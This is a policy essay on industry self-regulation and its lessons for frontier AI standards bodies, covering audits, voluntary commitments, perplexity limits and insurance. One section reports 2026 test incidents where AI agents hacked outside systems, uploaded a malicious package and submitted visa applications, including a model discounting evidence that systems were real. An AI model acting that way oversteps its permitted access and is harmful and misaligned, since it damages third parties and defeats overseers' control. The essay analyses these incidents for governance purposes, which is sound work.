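*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers reduce harm only if they more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates, by inspecting companies, adjusting premiums or refusing coverage. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research. Others have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes that protect them in court.

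In the earlier ten-firm example, a safety measure cost $10m a year and saved $5m for the firm that adopted it, but $23m for all ten together. An insurer that covered only that firm's losses would have no reason to pay for the measure, but one that covered all ten firms' losses would. In practice, few policies would cover a loss caused by a rival's bad publicity. Neither insurer would consider the $20bn of harm to people outside the industry unless courts could make the firms pay for it and the policies covered those payments.

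Trout found insurance most promising for catastrophes that harm people other than the company's customers, and favoured a specialized insurer, ideally owned by the companies it covers. The nuclear utilities' insurer comes close to this, although its policies cover losses at the plant site. Trout thought such an insurer was unlikely to emerge for AI developers without a law requiring insurance. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

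A government backstop is much harder to replace when most of the victims are outsiders. No case in the table shows companies accepting large costs year after year for outsiders' benefit without government backing for the rules. Rees called the regulator's power "the regulatory gorilla in the closet" and thought private regulation needed it. Other scholars think private bodies arise mainly where governments have failed to act. Both views can be right, because a body may appear where government is weak and still need stronger government to succeed.

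Government involvement can also do damage. In 2014 the European Parliament ordered regulators to build their own system for collecting incident reports, partly because they lacked full access to the airlines' data. IATA, the airlines' trade association, objected that employees would report less if a regulator could use their reports to punish them. The concern was reasonable, even though IATA had an obvious interest in keeping the data.

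### Features that help

Shared loss seems neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance. Utilities shared one grid in 2003 and mining pools shared one currency in 2014, but companies in both groups still took risks with what they shared. UL's manufacturers shared very little, yet they changed their products. Shared loss can still bring competitors together, and INPO might never have existed without it.

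A small, stable membership helps mainly when a body depends on peer pressure. INPO's president can name the worst performers to a room of chief executives who will meet again next year. UL couldn't do this with thousands of manufacturers, but it didn't need to because it could withdraw its label. Peer pressure in a small group may therefore partly replace formal penalties, though INPO's case doesn't prove this because its members also faced a regulator and an insurer.

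Separation from lobbying probably matters most while a body is writing its rules. The American Petroleum Institute's record shows how a lobby group can weaken them, but Responsible Care and the Center for Offshore Safety also lacked sanctions, so lobbying alone can't be blamed for their weak results. The UK government's review found that involving firms in designing a scheme adds expertise and encourages them to take part, but that giving them too much influence may lower its standards. Complete separation from the industry would therefore mean losing some expertise and making firms less willing to take part.

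Inspection is more useful and disputes are easier to settle when a hazard can be measured. Experts can partly compensate for poor measurements, as INPO's teams do when they warn executives about problems they sense but can't prove. But expert judgement is harder to defend when a company disagrees, and Philadelphia Electric resisted INPO's for years.

Control over new entrants matters more the faster an industry attracts newcomers. It seemed unimportant in nuclear power while the same utilities ran the same plants, but dozens of startups now want to build reactors, and many have not joined INPO. New York's battery law has a similar weakness, because people can still buy uncertified batteries outside the city.

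### Comparison with other studies

Nash judged codes by how ambitious their goals were and how firmly they committed members to act on them. The textile makers' code asked companies to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns. The chemical distributors' code told members to stop dealing with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it. Nash expected codes to work better if they had ambitious goals, specific requirements, and strong monitoring and sanctions. This broadly agrees with the ranking here.

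Nash also thought codes might work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. The evidence came from Howard and colleagues (2000), who had studied 16 mid-sized chemical companies in 1995. Inside their own plants, some companies responded to Responsible Care by merely documenting what they already did, while others committed significant resources and involved senior managers. But all 16 began auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals and demanded more of their distributors. A manufacturer can switch distributors fairly easily, whereas a trade association that expels a member loses that member's fees.

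This is good evidence that conduct changed, but it doesn't show that fewer chemicals spilled. By April 2000, outside auditors had checked more than 120 distributors and told only three to be verified again. The distributors may have prepared well, or the audit may have been easy. Nash suggested comparing distributors that handle association members' products with those that don't, which would be a better test.

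Gunningham and Rees (1997) were more optimistic about self-regulation, arguing that it can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts". They examined it from five angles: institutions between the state and the individual firm, industrial morality, the ways companies make responsibility part of their routines, outside pressure, and the roles of the state and third parties. The table covers the last two fairly well but has no column for morality or routines. This omission matters because the 16 chemical companies responded so differently to the same code. However, researchers would have to measure managers' values before a reform, or they might infer good values from good conduct.

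Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, compared aviation with nuclear power. They drew four lessons from each industry and based seven recommendations on them, five for industry consortia and two for national regulators. They concluded that voluntary initiatives can be important in making AI safer. Because they picked two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety, their comparison can help explain success but not how often such groups succeed. Both industries also have powerful regulators, which further limits what the comparison can show. The research organization RAND has studied security rules in a more varied group of industries that includes chemicals and health care.

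### Voluntary reporting in aviation

Aviation's reporting programmes are the main case for reducing punishment in return for information. *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms* (Mills and Reiss, 2014) studies programmes in which the FAA offers immunity or lighter enforcement to those who disclose problems. A pilot who misreads an instruction has a reason to hide the mistake if reporting it could end their career. With some protection, the pilot can warn others before the same mistake causes a crash.

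British Airways began a system of this kind in 1991. Its employees filed about 2,500 reports in 1992 and more than 8,000 in 1999, as they came to trust that managers would not punish them. IATA later took over an exchange that grew out of this system. In 2013 the exchange collected more than 160,000 reports from 177 airlines, with identifying details removed. A rise in reports can reflect more trust rather than more danger, and the same is true of reported violations on the power grid.

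A joint team of US government and industry experts set out in 1997 to cut the risk of death on commercial flights by 80% within ten years. Airlines adopted the team's safety measures voluntarily, and the risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. But the FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and there was no comparison group, so the team's own contribution is unknown. Mills studied three voluntary programmes and concluded that they made a worthwhile contribution but should complement rather than replace ordinary regulation (summarized in IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2010).

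Airlines also operate under strict rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists government approval of new designs, flight tests, compulsory accident reports and, in some cases, criminal charges. It also describes a weakness in these checks. The FAA lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from managers, and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. Even when people who report mistakes are protected, there still need to be inspectors whom the company can't pressure.

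Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but had not analysed them sufficiently or acted in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*). Local air traffic controllers had also raised concerns. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety Forum 2026 Report* describes a wider problem of organizations that are "data rich and insight poor".

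In October 2026 the FAA issued an order protecting certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*). The order may encourage more reports, but near Reagan National the FAA already had the warnings it needed.

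## Early observation: what frontier AI companies have promised and done

Frontier AI companies made their first joint safety promises in July 2023, so their record covers just over three years, compared with almost five decades for the nuclear utilities. They have promised a great deal in that time, but it is harder to find out what they did because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

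### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, less than a week after the White House announced safety commitments from seven AI companies. According to IAPP's *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*, the founders wanted the forum to use members' expertise for technical evaluations, benchmarks and industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

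In the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the forum's founders also announced a fund of more than $10m for AI safety research. The fund does not pay for inspections, and it is roughly a tenth of INPO's annual spending.

Most of the forum's published work is technical advice. It began with an update on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. Later reports explained how companies can carry out their safety frameworks, which are plans for detecting and responding to dangerous abilities in a model.

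In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, worrying new capabilities and flaws in their models. Unlike INPO, the forum depends entirely on what its members choose to share. It can't make a member delay a model, admit an auditor or pay a fine, and a member that resigned could keep selling its models to the same customers.

### The planned Standards Authority

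On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a US standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The Straits Times reported that he expected AI companies to provide most of the funding, because the body would need excellent engineers and enough computing power for large tests.

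OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI safety organization. By the end of that month, the companies were planning to go ahead without the government. The White House had considered a joint public and private regulator and drafted an executive order, but Stan reported that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, added that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. They are therefore copying FINRA without the government supervision it has, although they originally wanted that supervision.

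The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Besides writing rules for testing, incident reports and auditors, it would spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Its founders haven't decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members of the working group doubt it has the resources to keep up.

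Membership is also unsettled. According to 李, the first round of evaluations probably won't cover Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. These developers might come under the rules later if their models passed a capability threshold that the authority would set. Some people in the industry fear that this would let the founders shut out competitors, and the head of one smaller company has accused the leading laboratories of forming a cartel.

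The working group has discussed well-known candidates to lead the body, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano knows the subject well, but his board seat would give him a conflict of interest whenever the body judged OpenAI.

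The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was still no public sign of a launch, membership rules or penalties.

The likely founders of a frontier AI standards body still disagreed about what to measure, whereas boiler engineers could agree on how to measure pressure. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Four days later, in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure but argued that it was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable.

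### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) quotes its four commitments, which had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in December, and lists SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

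| Commitment | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
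| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the audit |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from staff and auditors | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no penalty and no enforcer. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Press accounts differ on how firm the December deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, called them binding but added that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*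 (2026), called the accord itself nonbinding.

The audit is weaker than it sounds because the auditor must judge whether a company's controls work as intended, and the company decides what they are intended to do. A company with modest controls could therefore pass. Responsible Care's outside audits had a similar weakness. The AI companies will also choose their own auditors, a month before they must have minimum standards for an auditor to check.

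The board committee may prove more useful, because under the accord auditors' reports would go to directors from the start. Peach Bottom's directors became involved only after the shutdown.

Zuckerberg drafted the accord after suggesting it to Trump at a state dinner, according to press reports summarized in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but did not sign. Zuckerberg opposes new regulation, so his drafting of the accord fits the theory that firms regulate themselves to head off a law. If that was the aim, it hasn't worked so far. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models.

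The administration may also have more influence over the companies than the accord gives it. One of the bills would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues said would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason to meet the deadlines even if it faces no fine for missing them. But this pressure depends on officials choosing to apply it, and a later administration could drop it without repealing anything.

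### Pledges in Paris and London

France, Canada and four other countries joined ten companies in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not.

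In early December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. One of the ten principles calls for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. An auditor would also find little in them to measure.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

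Seven AI companies signed eight voluntary promises in July 2023, and enough time has passed to compare those promises with what companies did. The promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) that they intended to keep the promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

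Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

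| Company | Share of indicators met | Forum member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes |
| Amazon | 67% | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | No |
| Apple | 13% | No |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | |

Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic comes from a single indicator, and the two scorers at first disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements.

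The companies did best on promises that also served their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, and only those two had tested their models for every kind of risk the commitments named. Security for model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%.

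These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it scored zero, even if it had good security reasons for saying nothing. Other scores were generous. Companies that made no audio or images got credit for keeping their promise to label them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

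The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. If scores had nothing to do with membership, the chance of this would be:

*1 ÷ (number of ways to choose 6 companies from 16) = 1 ÷ 8,008*

The members' higher scores are therefore unlikely to be luck, but selection bias is a good explanation. The forum's members include some of the largest technology companies, and all six were among the first seven to sign. The seventh, Inflection, signed just as early and scored only 37%, but it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The forum's technical advice may have helped its members, but the scores can't show how much.

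The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies before they signed. They recommended that companies making future commitments publish a report within about six months saying what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway.

*MIT Technology Review* had asked the first seven signatories about their progress after one year, and six replied. Wang and colleagues summarize the results as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming and on watermarks for AI-generated content, but less on sharing information and public reporting. The two reviews broadly agree, though both relied on what companies said about themselves.

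### Promises kept, weakened and dropped

Companies have also made their own promises, some more specific than anything they signed at the White House. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible for that research. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received that share.

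Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 policy, was to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. To keep such a promise, a company in that position, like the lone firm in the ten-firm example, needs either a rule that binds its rivals or a willingness to bear the loss.

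Companies have kept other promises better. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Most of the leading American developers did so in time, but xAI published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for a final version. Publishing a document costs a company little, so this record is weak evidence of how the companies would treat a rule that reduced their sales.

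Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the call. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

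The delay shows that a frontier company will sometimes delay its own work for safety without being forced to, but not that it would accept a delay someone else had chosen. According to Stan, Altman also told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI would slow down. Outsiders can't easily check such a promise unless they know how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

### Models that entered outside systems

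In 2026, several companies' models broke into real computer systems during tests. In the best-known case, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI published an account of the incident. Duball describes a later New York Times report, based partly on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored concerns staff raised months earlier about the security of its models.

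Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic blamed the faulty setup in part, but judged that the models had also behaved badly because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

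Meta and Google also confirmed incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). The disclosures usefully warned other developers about a specific mistake, but each company decided for itself what to investigate and publish. Anthropic's four incidents might mean that its models were more dangerous than its competitors' or that it had searched its records more carefully.

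The White House's AI task force took its first action after another case. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model the company was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force's leaders then warned all the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, one of the leaders, is to build a reporting system that would give the government early warning of hacks and other failures.

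Airlines' experience suggests that such a system will receive more reports if companies and their staff don't expect punishment for sending them. AI companies have reasons to fear legal action. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack accuse OpenAI of breaking a California computer crime law, and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Lawsuits also give companies a reason to prevent incidents, so protecting every report from the courts would weaken that incentive.

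California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1m per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's decisions on how to carry out the law as important for AI governance well beyond the state. The law will also make the accord harder to judge later, since a company may report an incident because the law requires it rather than because it promised to.

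### How companies and critics read the record

Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start", and Huang saw "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". Amodei was more cautious. He said after the same meeting that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. The signatories therefore don't agree on how much remains to be done.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race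 between companies would reduce the risks. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the value of another organization, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating one.

The critics are right that no outside body has yet made a frontier company keep a burdensome voluntary promise, but the record is too short to show that none could. There are only a few frontier developers, and there is no equivalent of the chemical industry's yearly emission reports for comparing them.

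Even with a reliable count of incidents, a year or two would prove little. Suppose that a company averages two serious incidents a year, and that a good safety body would cut the average to one. The chance of seeing no more than one incident in a given year would be:

*without the body: e*<sup>−2</sup> *× (1 + 2) ≈ 41%*

*with the body: e*<sup>−1</sup> *× (1 + 1) ≈ 74%*

A year with few or no incidents would therefore be only weak evidence that the body worked. The calculation also assumes that the models stay the same, but each new generation can do more and companies give it more freedom to act. Recorded incidents could rise even if the body was useful, or fall because a company had stopped looking for them.

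Microsoft and Amazon, which both develop AI models but did not sign the accord, make a weak comparison group for it. There are only two of them, and both already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft has also signed the pledges in Paris and London, so it has not stayed out of such agreements.

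## Applying the record: designing a standards body for frontier AI

The founders of an AI standards body can't wait years for reliable incident data, so they have to design it largely from other industries' experience. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, which should make peer pressure easier. But the industry lacks several other features that would help a standards body, and only a government could supply some of them.

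### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

An accident at one AI company could hurt its rivals by bringing stricter laws, or help them by driving customers to their products. Signs of stricter regulation appeared in 2026. After dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would apply to all AI developers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But a business that stops trusting one company's model can usually switch to a competitor's, so AI companies have less reason than reactor owners to fear each other's accidents.

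For example, an accident might cost a company $4bn in profits, $3bn of which goes to its rivals. If new laws cost those rivals $2bn, they still come out $1bn ahead and have no financial reason to help prevent the accident. They would lose money only if the laws cost them more than $3bn.

Congress could make AI companies share the loss, as it did with nuclear operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the operator's insurance covers, every other reactor operator has to contribute. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this gave operators a strong reason to watch each other and was part of why they founded INPO. Three Mile Island was clearly the more immediate cause, but the incentive is real. If five AI rivals each had to contribute $500m after the accident in the example, their combined $1bn gain would become a $1.5bn loss.

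### Developers who stay out

Hoffman (2026) wrote in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part" of an AI version of the oil cartel OPEC. A law could make Meta join, but Chinese developers are much harder to reach. Many of them publish their models' weights, and the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that such models are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released.

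*Beyond Training* rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. Fifteen relied on technology that companies already sell, but none was adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Someone who retrains an open model can also remove the safeguards built into it. An AI standards body therefore couldn't control entry to its industry as completely as FINRA does. It could make cloud companies and government contractors avoid unapproved models, but it couldn't stop people from downloading them.

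This matters most for rules that slow members down, since outsiders could catch up. It matters much less for rules about keeping test models off the internet or protecting weights from theft, which are a small burden by comparison. Better protection would also make it harder for outsiders to catch up by stealing a member's model.

### Inspecting unreleased models

An inspector who first sees a model shortly before release may be too late. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues pointed out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies may use their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, where regulators can't see them. The break-ins of 2026 also happened during companies' own tests. California's recommendations would therefore require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

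The operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom showed how much visiting inspectors can miss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal rules, would place independent examiners inside AI companies, as federal agencies do at large banks and nuclear plants. INPO borrows some of its inspectors from its members, but this would be harder in AI because a rival's employee could quickly learn valuable research secrets. An AI body would need its own permanent inspectors, and would have to pay them enough to compete with the companies they inspect.

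*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) recommended regulating the company as a whole rather than each model, because models change often.

### The dispute over perplexity

A body that limits what members may build needs a measure they can't easily dispute or manipulate. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

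A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates a probability for each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*probability*) over the tokens that actually came next, and:

*perplexity = e*<sup>loss</sup>

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). At a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. That is a perplexity of about 2, which means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

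*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, described three drawbacks of such a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers, which can greatly improve it without changing its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models.

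| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 would have been the first of these models to reach a limit based only on loss, although o3 was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit would have reflected very little of the progress between the two models.

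Kaplan also objected that companies can shift the number by changing how they train or test a model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. Among 19 open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so:

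*share of progress that would continue = 6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%*

The 95% confidence interval is 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considered far from certain, a perplexity limit would slow progress by at most half, although Pachocki called it a "stopping point".

Companies' figures also aren't comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Imagine two models that predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300:

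*900 ÷ 1,000 = 0.90*

*900 ÷ 1,300 = 0.69*

The second model would appear to have reached Pachocki's danger zone, and the first to be far from it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this. A standards body could also test every model on the same unpublished text. Each company now tests its models on its own private code.

Cheating is harder to rule out. Ivanov gave the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could be extremely capable. An inspector with full access would notice a trick this crude but might miss a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

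Kaplan is right that perplexity shouldn't be the only limit. Anthropic favours combining measures of general capability, of a model's ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers themselves, but companies could dispute them more easily. Whichever measures a body chooses, it could copy the boiler code's margin for error by setting limits well below the level at which experts expect trouble. It should also take the measurements itself. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies, while neither of OpenAI's essays on limits mentioned outside checks.

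### Penalties for very large companies

Delaying a model can cost a frontier company far more than an ordinary fine. Take a company with $50bn in yearly sales whose next model would raise them by 10%. A six-week delay would cost it:

*0.10 × $50bn × 6 ÷ 52 ≈ $577m*

If inspectors had a 25% chance of catching a company that skipped the delay, the fine would have to be about $2.3bn to deter it. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1m per violation, which is less than the cost of two hours of the delay.

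Blocking a model's release would hurt a company much more, but only a government can reliably do that if the company objects. Large customers could also make membership valuable by buying only from members. If federal agencies did this, an expelled company would lose all its sales to them.

### Would insurers help?

Insurers did much of the enforcement for electrical goods and reactors, but they would struggle to price an AI catastrophe. Aashishreddy argues that nuclear insurers could estimate risks because reactor designs were stable, physics limited the ways they could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI models change quickly, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on. If experts put the yearly chance of a $50bn accident between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between $5m and $500m a year. An insurer that charged the lower amount might go bankrupt,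 and few companies would choose to pay the higher one.

Proving who caused the harm may also be difficult. The source of a reactor leak is usually clear. But if a model's advice contributes to a biological attack through several steps, its developer will probably dispute responsibility in court, and its insurer might never have to pay.

Insurers could more easily cover smaller, more frequent losses, such as a model breaking into a customer's computers. They could inspect companies before covering them, as nuclear insurers' engineers do. For catastrophes, the government would probably have to cover losses above some limit. Kierans and colleagues pointed out that the Price-Anderson Act limits liability but not the damage an accident can do. A similar limit for AI would make insurance possible but leave companies with no financial reason to prevent harm above the limit.

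Courts may give voluntary standards some force even without insurance. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues describe, a US court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugs lacked one, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. An AI company therefore can't be sure that following a weak industry standard will protect it from liability, and a company that ignores a strict one gives plaintiffs a useful argument. But a court normally awards damages only after someone has been harmed.

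### Comparing the proposals

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, described four models for protecting advanced AI from theft and misuse. The study drew on interviews with experts and an examination of seven US security regimes, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The regimes worked less well when leadership, requirements, checks or enforcement was weak. The table adds Ball's proposal to RAND's four models.

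| Design | Who takes part | Who checks | Main penalty | RAND's view of likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every high-risk developer | Government inspectors and testers | Rising penalties, suspension of operations | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want government business | Outside assessors | Loss of authorization | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low |
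| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No common system | None | Low |
| Ball's licensed private bodies | Volunteers | Private bodies that the government authorizes | Loss of protection from some lawsuits | Not rated |

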